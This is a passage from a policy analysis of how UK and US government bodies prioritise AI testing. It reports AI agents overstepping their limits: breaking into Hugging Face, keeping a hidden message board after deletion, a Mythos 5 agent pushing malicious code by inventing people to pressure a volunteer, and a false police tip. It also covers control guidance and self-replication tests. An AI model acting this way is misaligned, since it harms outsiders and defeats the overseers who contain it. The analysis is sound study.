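When Apollo published its report, most of the evidence on loss of control came from staged demonstrations and minor mishaps. The UK institute had said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that no model it tested had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. Several events in the summer of 2026 changed the debate.

In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI researchers later said that the agents had exchanged information and assignments for weeks on an improvised message board, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. When OpenAI deleted the board, the agents made another and continued. Anthropic disclosed breaches that occurred during its own tests, and Meta reported that one of its models had exploited a vulnerability at another company after a testing error gave the model internet access.

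The UK institute then found a case in its own laboratory, disclosing on 4 August that agents in a cyber exercise had acted against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. In the worst case, an agent based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it. The volunteer refused, and the institute found no evidence of resulting harm.

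Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. Mythos 5 exceeded its task in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth. It would be a mistake to treat that as a failure rate, because the institute had turned off some of the developers' safeguards and allowed internet access. The runs were also not independent, since some agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had left behind. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* warns against applying such figures to products on sale.

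AISI attributed the behaviour mainly to the agents' persistence with a hard task. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone or explicitly forbidden it. Some of the prompts also contained a mistake that made the task look impossible to solve within its limits. But in some runs an agent overstepped those limits even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

The institute also studied why the model had behaved this way. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its earlier actions and let it continue. They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the model attacked just as often. It sometimes agreed that an attack would be harmful and then went ahead, or wrongly concluded that the target was simulated.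 Mythos 5 did this more often than less capable Anthropic models. This suggests that the problem may not disappear as models improve, although a comparison of one company's models is weak evidence. Anthropic said its own systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga counted roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. About half affected an outside party. One Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and Anthropic did not discover it for 72 days. The executive believes the true total is over 80, but that is his own tally, and his company sells protection against such incidents.

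All of these events were deviations by Apollo's standard. They still matter for how a programme should work, because they happened while companies and a government were training or testing models. An evaluation shortly before release would have come too late to prevent them. The British case also shows that testing can create the risk. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its most dangerous cyber evaluations and could not resume most of its evaluation work until around the start of October.

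### The American guidance on control incidents

On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published guidance on control incidents, with ten practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. An agent can cause a control incident by breaching limits that its operator only implied, or by undermining human oversight. The agencies define a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have become an incident.

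The National Law Review lists examples of control incidents that do not involve hacking, such as moving machinery without permission, contacting outsiders or making unauthorised payments. The British agents' behaviour would probably count as a control incident. Their operators had not specified what was forbidden online, but the definition includes implicit limits, and deceiving a stranger was clearly outside the exercise. The agencies' threshold is much lower than Apollo's, since one significant unauthorised payment could meet it.

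Much of the advice is standard security practice. Organisations should give agents only the access they need, watch them as they work and be able to shut them down quickly. They should start a training run or test only if senior leaders accept the risk. Other parts are specific to AI. After an incident during training, for example, developers should make sure that their repairs do not teach the model to hide similar behaviour in future, which is not a risk when repairing a server.

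The document offers advice and does not set up a testing programme. According to The Vanguard USA, it advises organisations to test their controls with people and AI systems before relying on them, and to bring in independent auditors. Organisations can then voluntarily report incidents to the US centre and the NSA. The agencies do not commit to testing any model for loss of control or to publishing results. The centre does have relevant skills, since ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that the practices draw on its experience of running secure tests of frontier models.

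Although the practices are voluntary, the National Law Review expects courts and insurers to use them to judge whether a company acted reasonably. That would encourage companies to control their agents better, but it would not show the government how likely the next model is to exceed its limits. The United States now has a definition of loss of control and somewhere to send reports of it, but still no public commitment to test for it.

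### Objections

Sceptics doubt that these incidents reveal much about AI systems in normal use. An OpenAI spokesperson told Scientific American that the British test conditions "do not reflect ordinary use", and the institute found no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. This is a fair objection to estimates of how often such behaviour occurs. It is less persuasive as a claim that the behaviour occurs only in tests, because Stix and colleagues cite two milder cases from 2025 that involved ordinary users. One was the deleted database. In the other, OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without asking when the user had only told it to find the cheapest option. So far, the alarming evidence comes from permissive tests rather than ordinary use, where the recorded harms have been small.

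Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks that talk of AI "going rogue" obscures the human decisions behind the incidents. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American. Machine-learning systems have long found shortcuts that satisfy their instructions but defeat the purpose. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, complained that people had lumped together different failures. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta connected their tests to the internet by accident, and the UK institute did so on purpose. He said the common factor was a lack of monitoring.

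Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, replied that agents from several developers had chosen unauthorised routes when the routes looked useful. He argued that developers have a great deal of money at stake in preventing this, "and they still can't do it".

Martin and Hobbhahn can both be right. Monitoring affects whether somebody catches an agent in time, but it does not explain why the agent chose to deceive a stranger. Mitchell's explanation would be enough if the behaviour stopped once testers corrected their prompts and stated the limits clearly. The British follow-up suggests that it is not enough for Mythos 5, which continued after researchers told it that the target was real. The follow-up does not settle the question for other models, or for agents given an explicit prohibition.

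Some commentators suggested in Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* that the incidents were a publicity stunt to show off powerful products. That does not fit the British case well, because the UK institute sells no models and had to admit that it was not monitoring its own test properly.

A more serious objection is that loss of control does not need separate priority because security programmes are already taking it on. The body that found the British incident has "security" in its name, and security agencies helped to write the American guidance. Their work on such failures also began before the summer. In May, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of NIST slides, quoted the AI Action Plan's call to limit the damage to critical services "if systems fail", a phrase that includes failures without an attacker. Apollo's own recommendation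 to restrict permissions is a long-established security principle.

This objection is largely right about containment but weaker on testing. A security team can block an agent's access without knowing whether the model would misuse it, but a government that wants to know whether the next model will be harder to control has to study the model's behaviour. In the United States, the threshold for covered frontier models is still based only on cyber capability, so two skilled hacking models could receive the same designation even if one stays within its limits and the other ignores them. NIST's plans are also tentative on this point. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a first part on cybersecurity incidents and only a "possible" second part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

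Some losses of control might not set off a security alarm. Stix and colleagues warn of a "creeping problem", in which nobody can identify the moment when people lost control. If an organisation gradually let an AI system make more of its decisions, each step could be authorised and no agent would have to break a rule.

### Common ground with the other two views

People who put loss of control first share the security camp's concern with very large and irreversible harm. Both also need early access to models, versions with reduced safeguards and secure places to run them. A test of whether a model can break into computers can serve both groups, because such a model is useful to a criminal and harder to contain if it acts on its own. When Burnham warned MPs about AI escaping human control, he relied partly on the UK institute's cyber results. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control,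 Burnham warns* reports that the length of cyber tasks models could complete by themselves had been doubling every eight months, and that the doubling time had fallen to under five months by February.

People who want loss of control to be its own priority agree with advocates of testing for social harms that a product can do serious damage when nobody intends any. Both groups also think a model's score means little unless you know where people use the model and what it can affect. The volunteer who received the fraudulent code, like a rejected job applicant, had not agreed to deal with an AI system and had no way to test it beforehand. But the two groups do not necessarily want the same list of priorities. The Center for AI Policy called malfunction an "objective harm" but considered the merit of preventing bias debatable.

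## Does security work displace other work?

Each of the three camps wants governments to do more of the testing it favours, and each may suspect that the others' priorities are using up the budget. The usual complaint is that security work takes money, staff, access to models or public attention away from work on social harms.

To prove that security work displaces work on social harms, critics would have to show that work on social harms fell, or grew more slowly than it otherwise would have, and that security work was the cause. A budget paper that moved money from a bias team to a cyber team would be good evidence. A rise in one kind of work and a fall in the other would be much weaker evidence, because something else could have caused both changes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes this point about a related claim, that talk of existential risk distracts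 from present harms by feeding hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT brought in the investment, which then led to the alarm. For testing programmes, the obvious common cause is a change of government, since new ministers may like security work and dislike work on bias.

### Money

The US centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* (Cummings, 2026), an article for a company that sells help with grant applications, reports that Congress gave the centre the same amount in the 2024, 2025 and 2026 financial years. If so, the June 2025 mandate added to the centre's duties but not its budget, and security work is most likely to displace other work under those conditions. But the centre had little work on social harms to displace. NIST has a separate $45 million for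 research on AI measurement, and Cummings does not say how it is divided among subjects.

In Britain, DSIT (2025) planned to give the institute £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the following four years, enough to "maintain current operations". It did not divide the money by subject either. In October 2026, ministers announced £120 million on top of these plans.

Funding for the four later years totals £240 million, or about 0.4% of the £58.5 billion that DSIT expected to spend on research and development over the same period. Most of that £58.5 billion is committed to universities, space and other programmes, but a department with that budget could probably still have paid for some bias testing without taking anything from the institute's cyber team.

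The AI Security Institute's grants partly show how it divides money between subjects. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* described a £5 million fund for areas critical to national security. The institute then used the same fund to support research on four priorities of its societal resilience team: overreliance on AI in critical systems, fraud and crime, financial instability, and emotional dependence on chatbots. A fund presented as security research therefore helped pay for work on emotional dependence, a social harm.

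A larger sum went to research relevant to loss of control. By February 2026 the institute's Alignment Project, which funds work on making AI systems behave as intended, had £27 million, including money from partners, and had chosen 60 projects. If research on social harms is losing out on grants, it may be losing them to research on loss of control as much as to research on cyber attacks.

### Staff

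The UK's AI Security Institute had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*, and now has more than 100 technical staff. Chris Summerfield, whom it hired to lead its work on societal impacts, is still its research director. The institute has not published the size of each team, so the share of staff working on social harms could have fallen while their number rose.

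The best-documented case of security work displacing other work was caused by a recent cyber exercise that went wrong, not by ministers' priorities. After agents in the exercise acted against real people, the institute could not resume most of its evaluation work until around the start of October 2026. Some of the delayed tests presumably had nothing to do with hacking, so the exercise temporarily displaced work that would otherwise have gone ahead.

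It is unclear whether the interruption affected research on social harms. The institute's human influence and societal resilience teams published nothing on its blog between 8 June and late October, but that gap began two months before the institute disclosed the incident. Studies with volunteers may also depend less on the secure computing systems the institute had to rebuild.

If the institute publishes less on social harms in 2027, the reason could be harder to identify because a government reorganisation may have contributed. In July 2026, Computer Weekly reported that peers had asked what would happen to funding while a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade was getting started. Lionel Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, expected the transition to take 12 months and wanted assurances that the institute would keep its momentum.

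### What the two bodies published

Published output is a rough substitute for the missing figures on staff and spending. The table below counts posts on the AI Security Institute's blog up to 26 October 2026, before and after the institute was renamed on 14 February 2025. Each post counts once, under the team that wrote it, or under its subject if the blog names no team. The count leaves out posts labelled "Organisation", most of which announce partnerships, grants and events.

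| Subject | Before the renaming | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack and autonomous systems | 1 | 10 |
| Safeguards, control and model behaviour | 4 | 18 |
| Chemistry and biology | 0 | 2 |
| Human influence and societal resilience | 1 | 8 |
| Evaluation methods and engineering | 2 | 15 |
| Other | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 55 |

Human influence and societal resilience were the subject of one of the eight posts before the renaming (13%) and eight of the 55 afterwards (15%). Eight early posts are too few to establish a trend, since one more on these subjects would have raised the early share to 22%. Two of the eight later posts on these subjects are about crime and fraud, and without them the later share is 11%. The number of posts on these subjects rose, and the counts do not show that their share fell.

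Leaving out posts labelled "Organisation" also affects the result. Those posts include the February 2024 testing plan, which contained the career-advice test, and three early reports on testing models for dangerous capabilities. With those four included, two of the 12 posts before the renaming, or 17%, were about social harms. Including the later "Organisation" posts that report research would leave the share after the renaming at about 14%. The fall is small and depends entirely on one document about bias.

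Blog posts are also a poor measure of effort, because one may report a year of experiments with thousands of volunteers and another a short software update. The AI Security Institute withholds most of its work on chemistry and biology, so a count of two posts must badly understate it. In its review of 2025, the institute said it had deepened its sets of tests for cyber, chemical and biological risks and for alignment. The tests it repeats across models therefore seem to have grown mainly in security and loss of control, while much of the work on people was done in separate studies.

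Those studies continued. In September 2025 the institute published research on voters' use of chatbots, and that December it published a large persuasion study in the journal *Science*. In 2026 it examined sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, and produced a benchmark in five languages that tests whether an AI system discloses that it is an AI when asked. The societal resilience team analysed 177,000 tools for AI agents to find out what people were using agents to do.

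Testing for bias did stop, at least in public. None of the 55 later posts is about discrimination, but neither is any post from the year between the testing plan and the renaming. Kyle's letter made the institute less likely to resume this testing, but its researchers had apparently moved on to psychological effects a year earlier.

Privacy is a less clear case. In July 2025 the institute reported on a joint international exercise that tested agents for fraud, cybersecurity threats and leaks of sensitive information. Testing for leaks covers only the part of privacy closest to security.

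There is less to count for the US centre, whose news page at NIST listed 21 items in about May 2026, 10 from before the renaming of June 2025 and 11 from after it. None is mainly about discrimination, privacy or emotional dependence. The only item that involved testing for false information was the 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, which came after the renaming and tested for Chinese Communist Party narratives.

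Security reporting on American models did disappear from the centre's list. Before the renaming, the centre and its British counterpart published joint evaluations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Afterwards, the centre's published evaluations were mainly of Chinese models. In July 2026 the two bodies published another joint test, of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which covered only cyber capabilities. The public therefore lost some security findings too, which a shift of effort towards security cannot explain.

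### What moved elsewhere

NIST did most of its work on social harms outside the centre. On 28 May 2024, it launched Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme to test AI systems together with the people and settings around them. ARIA belongs to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, so the centre's new mandate did not directly close it. In March 2026, NIST's slides for an advisory committee still listed ARIA among the laboratory's programmes, as a source of help for organisations that want to evaluate the effects of their own systems (NIST, 2026). NIST had therefore not formally dropped the programme, but the slides do not show how active it was.

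The same laboratory runs the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which NIST launched in July 2026. In the programme's road map, NIST (2026) describes how it works:

1. An outside organisation supplies a dataset that nobody else can obtain, with a task to perform on it.
2. A developer or researcher volunteers a model.
3. NIST runs the model on the hidden data, so that the model cannot have learned the answers in training.
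4. NIST publishes the score, with a measure of its uncertainty, on a public leaderboard.

AITE began with three tests and results from a single model. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, models that handle both images and text analyse pictures from quantum science, genomics and public safety in the first tasks. None tests for fairness. NIST wants to offer hundreds of tests eventually, and the rules would let a university or civil rights group propose a test for discrimination. In the early phases, though, NIST will choose datasets partly by how easy they are to add. So far AITE has not taken over any work on social harms, although it could include such work.

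In Britain, it is hard to tell whether the programmes that Kyle credited with handling bias, the Fairness Innovation Challenge and DSIT's work on AI assurance, have grown. DSIT's spending plans have a line for the institute but none for the challenge. The funding may not have ended, since the table leaves out some programmes and the challenge may be part of a larger budget. But readers cannot use the plans to check whether spending on fairness rose when the institute turned away from bias.

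### Access to models

A security test uses up money but not access, because two teams can query the same model at once. The teams compete mainly for time before release, computing power, and the willingness of the developer's staff to help. Good evidence of crowding out would be a developer refusing a test for social harms because it was already helping with a security test. No developer or tester has publicly reported such a refusal.

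Agreements with developers offer some indirect evidence. In the March 2026 slides, NIST said that its memoranda with developers let the centre's staff ignore the usual terms of service to jailbreak models and look for security problems. NIST mentioned no similar permission for studying effects on users. The British institute's agreement with Microsoft in May 2026 was broader, covering high-risk capabilities, safeguards and research on societal resilience. The institute's earlier partnership with ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, covered both the security and the social implications of the company's technology. So a body known for security testing can still get companies to cooperate on other subjects if it asks them to.

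### Public attention

Of the four claims, researchers have tested only the one about attention by experiment. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. Some participants read the headlines and opening text of five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how serious they would be.

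| Study (2024) | Participants | Effect of existential-risk stories on views of immediate harms |
|---|---|---|
| 1, February | 3,000 in the US | AI rated more capable of causing them, by 0.18 on a 5-point scale |
| 2, May | 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK | Impact rated lower by 0.42 on a 10-point scale, just short of significance after correction |
| 3, June | 4,800 in the US | No reliable effect on capability, likelihood or impact |

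The stories raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 points in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms.

The only result that supports the distraction claim is a fall in perceived impact in the second study. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so a few were likely to look significant by chance, and they corrected for this. After the correction, the fall had a p-value of 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. It did not recur in the larger third study, but that study recruited only Americans, so it did not repeat the test on British participants.

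Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reach a compatible conclusion from research on how to communicate about AI. They report that messages centred on extinction have not kept the public engaged, and that concern rises more when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. If that is right, stories about catastrophe probably do not draw much public attention away from nearer harms.

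These findings are weaker evidence about governments. People can worry more about one danger without worrying less about another, but time an evaluator spends on one test is unavailable for others. The participants in the experiments also read about threats to humanity's survival, not government testing for cyber attack risks. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see AI as human, considers the experiments evidence against distraction in individuals but notes that they leave open the question of effects on institutional agendas, funding and expertise. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible. Testing that argument would require a study of officials and budgets.

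### Displacement or removal

A government can also drop work because it does not want it done, which is different from displacement. If the security programme ended or the budget doubled, work that had been dropped for lack of money might return, but work that ministers had rejected would not.

In the United States, the evidence points mostly to other work being removed rather than displaced by security work. The AI Action Plan called for NIST to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework, a revision NIST still listed as future work in March 2026. Deleting those references frees no money or staff for cyber tests. Leaving the report on the Arlington exercise unpublished also freed none, because NIST had already paid for the work and finished the report.

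The work that the administration has dropped reflects its political preferences more than any division between security and social harms. Work that it wanted has continued, including work on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), which harm many people who have nothing to do with national security. The Action Plan asked NIST to consider developing its programme for evaluating deepfake detection tools, and NIST planned to release the first test kit in September 2026.

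The centre also had duties besides security. Its focus areas in the March slides included helping the economy to adopt AI and promoting American AI abroad, and it was organising discussions on what keeps hospitals, schools and banks from using the technology. If the centre had been free to study social harms, these duties, like its cyber tests, would have left it less time to do so.

The British case is harder to classify. Kyle told the committee that others were handling bias, not that the institute lacked the money to study it. That is neither displacement nor outright rejection. Limited capacity may have influenced the institute's plans in early 2024, but that explanation is less convincing now that the institute has far more staff.

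The extra £120 million should make it clearer why bias is off the institute's list. Managers can now ask ministers to put it back if a shortage of money was the reason. If it stays off, the remit is the more likely reason. In the United States, the White House has asked Congress to nearly triple the centre's budget, but the money would probably not lead to tests for bias while the same administration is removing the subject from NIST's guidance.

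## How strong is the evidence for each kind of risk?

The UK institute's managers need to know how strong the evidence for each risk is to spend its extra £120 million well. A test can show that a model is able to do something harmful, and a trial can show whether people achieve more with the model's help. Neither shows that anyone has been harmed. Researchers need records from ordinary use for that, and those records often don't establish what caused the harm.

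### Cyber attack

The UK's AI Security Institute tests hacking ability on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, according to the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, tested the following month, finished in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the increase could easily be luck. But the newer version also completed a second range, Cooling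 Tower, which no model had solved before.

Nobody was defending either network, and the models started with access. The institute therefore built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and on 1 December 2026 it published results for the hardest, Zero Energy, which imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the range's protections, which include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators and automated software that watches for attacks. The designers did not deliberately build in a route through the network. They gave each model one goal, to recover a scrambled form of the password for the research network's main administrator account.

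| Range | Reported in 2026 | Model | Runs in which it succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
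| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the figure for GPT-6 Astra leaves out one run that an unrelated fault cut short. These results are much harder to attribute to luck. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. If the runs were independent, this implies with 95% confidence that it would succeed at least 78% of the time under the same conditions. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

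The test conditions favoured the models, though. The institute had disabled the models' safeguards, and there was no security team to respond. It had also turned off a group of Windows security features that did not work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router gave the models access to internal systems from the start, so they did not have to break in from outside. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* quotes the institute's view that its findings are "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable claim about the models' skill, since a larger budget or a human guide might improve their results, but the danger to a real company could be lower than the findings suggest.

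In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, similarly cautions against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. He also notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

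The trend is less certain than the individual results. In February 2026, the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Leaving out any one model keeps the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The institute also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks using results from METR, a research non-profit, which provides some independent support. But the institute had timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of those six, so the test was too easy to measure how much better they were.

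Safeguards keep most criminals from using these abilities, but perhaps not for long. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports the institute's finding that leading models anyone can download had matched the cyber performance of closed models from four to seven months earlier. Users can easily bypass the safeguards on such models. If the gap stays similar, the developers' restrictions would delay wide access to the Astra models' abilities by months.

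The evidence that attackers are doing more damage because of AI is much weaker. The institute did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker. The Straits Times mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British department, but AI may not have made much difference to them.

### Biological weapons

For biology, researchers have tested people as well as models. The UK institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that non-experts with AI models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as non-experts with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The institute also said that novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that models were more helpful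 than experts with doctorates when an experiment went wrong.

The fivefold figure is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 15% to 75% are both fivefold, but the second would be far more alarming. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) also stresses that the institute's tests took place under controlled conditions and do not represent real-world use.

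A randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026) is more reassuring. The researchers assigned 153 novices to work with either AI models or the internet only. In the group with models, 5.2% completed a core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. Random assignment is a considerable strength because it makes it unlikely that one group was more talented.

But hardly anyone completed the sequence. If the two groups were about the same size, the percentages correspond to four people with models and five without. A rough 95% interval for the difference in completion rates runs from about 9 percentage points worse with models to about 6 points better. The trial makes a very large benefit unlikely, but it cannot rule out that models roughly double a novice's chance of finishing.

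A later statistical model gave more reason for concern. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, although the interval around that estimate included the possibility of no effect. Small gains could matter if they compound over a long project. If a project has five independent stages, and a novice's chance of passing each one rises from 50% to 70% (a 1.4-fold increase), the chance of finishing all five rises from about 3% to about 17%. Real stages are not independent, but the example shows why even a modest effect on each task would worry a biosecurity specialist.

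The British findings and the trial do not necessarily conflict, because someone can write a sound protocol and still contaminate the samples. The institute withholds many details of its biological work, so outsiders cannot check how difficult its laboratory tasks were compared with the trial's. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and its result may not hold for models from late 2026. The evidence on chemistry is no stronger, since the graduates in the DualChem study only answered written questions.

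The evidence for biological risk justifies more trials, preferably with newer models and enough participants to detect a moderate effect. It is still far from showing that a novice with a chatbot could make a weapon.

### Loss of control

For years, most evidence on loss of control came from tests of whether a model could do things that would make it hard to contain. According to Transformer, the UK institute reported that models' success rate on its self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The same models struggled to gain and keep access to new computing resources, and the institute thought they were unlikely to copy themselves in real conditions.

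The agent incidents of summer 2026 added evidence of how models behave when nobody has asked them to do harm. But most of these incidents happened during training and testing, so they are weak evidence of how often agents would exceed their limits in an ordinary office. Researchers still rely almost entirely on judgement to estimate the chance of an irreversible catastrophe.

### Persuasion, dependence and discrimination

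Persuasion is the best measured of the social harms, partly because researchers can run experiments on it in minutes. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), a preprint from the UK institute and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

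The donation result is better evidence than a change of opinion on a questionnaire, because the participants gave up something of value. Skilled humans are also a more demanding comparison than the internet search that biology researchers use. But raising money for a cause is not in itself harmful. The study supports the claim that AI could make manipulation more effective, but it doesn't show how many people will use AI for that purpose, or how much persuasion people encounter when they are free to close the window. As with cyber attacks, the evidence shows an impressive ability, and the harm depends on what people do with it.

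The evidence on emotional dependence is nearly the reverse. The suicides that the Singapore report cites show that models can respond very badly to someone in danger, but these cases cannot establish how many of those people would have lived without the chatbot, since people may turn to one because they are already ill or alone.

The same difficulty affects comparisons between heavy and light users. If heavy users are lonelier, the chatbot may have made them lonely, loneliness may have led them to the chatbot, or both. Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to different amounts or styles of use, as in the biology trial, and measuring their loneliness over a few months. Testing the effect on suicide this way would be unethical, and suicide is rare enough that even a large trial would probably record too few cases to show an effect.

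Evaluators can sometimes isolate the cause of discrimination precisely. The UK institute's career-advice test did so by varying only the fictional teenager's background, but it didn't include any real teenagers who followed the advice.

Records from deployed systems, by contrast, show real consequences for real people but can leave the cause unclear. In the prison profiling that the Joint Committee on Human Rights described, a difference in outcomes between groups could come from the algorithm, from the past policing and sentencing that shaped its data, or from how staff use its scores. An investigator would have to separate these causes to know whether a different model would help.

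Social harms can be real even when people dispute who or what is responsible, as in these cases. A person unfairly refused a job has suffered a loss even if lawyers disagree about whether the software, its data or the employer was to blame. The dispute matters mostly for deciding whether testing the model could have prevented that loss.

### What incident counts leave out

Comparisons of risks based on incident counts depend heavily on who notices and reports the incidents. The Mitiga executive's tally of unauthorised actions by AI agents, for example, relied on what four companies chose to disclose. A company that searches its logs carefully will report more incidents than a careless one, and could look more dangerous as a result.

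This bias is worse for discrimination. A break-in leaves traces on a computer, and the owner has a motive to investigate, but a rejected applicant rarely has any evidence to start from. Cases of emotional dependence may reach the public only when a family goes to court or speaks to a journalist, so the most extreme ones are likely to be overrepresented. Publicity also affects the trend, because reports of any harm tend to rise once people have heard of it.

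Most counts also lack a denominator. Thirty incidents would be much more alarming in a thousand agent runs than in a billion. Unusually, the AI Security Institute reported both the total number of runs in its own failed exercise and the number that went wrong.

Incident counts can show that a kind of harm occurs and how it came about, but they are a poor basis for judging whether cyber incidents are more common than discriminatory decisions.

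### What 272 experts thought

Without comparable measurements, researchers can ask experts to place all the risks on one scale. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, did this with 272 specialists from 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds, they see how others answered and why, and can revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed them all.

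Each participant judged the severity of only the risks they knew about from a list of 24. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. A catastrophic outcome could be, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy.

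The researchers asked for answers under two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and companies add no new measures against AI risks. On average, participants gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe in that scenario. These were the five with the highest average severity, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
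| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) |
| Competitive dynamics, or an AI race | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) |
| Weapons and cyber attacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) |

In the second scenario, governments and companies take "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures. Five risks still had a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophe: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyber attacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power. The chance of catastrophe from misalignment, the listed risk closest to loss of control, fell by 8 percentage points to 9%.

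The scores in the table are almost identical, so they do not justify ranking any of these five risks above another. Supporters of a security focus can fairly cite the high scores for weapons and cyber attacks, but the list also includes false information, which the UK government and the Trump administration have both treated as marginal to their testing programmes, and concentration of power, which a test of a model can hardly measure.

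The researchers asked participants to choose up to three main concerns from the full list, and opinion was divided. Weapons and cyber attacks came first with only 26.8%, while concentration of power had 23.5% and disinformation and influence had 22.1%. Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence, ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that participants may have considered factors the severity scale didn't measure, or that risks outside their own field came to mind more easily.

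### How much weight the probabilities can bear

Saeri and colleagues describe their figures, including the 21% chance of catastrophe within five years, as summaries of what experts believe, not calibrated frequencies. There are good reasons to be careful with them.

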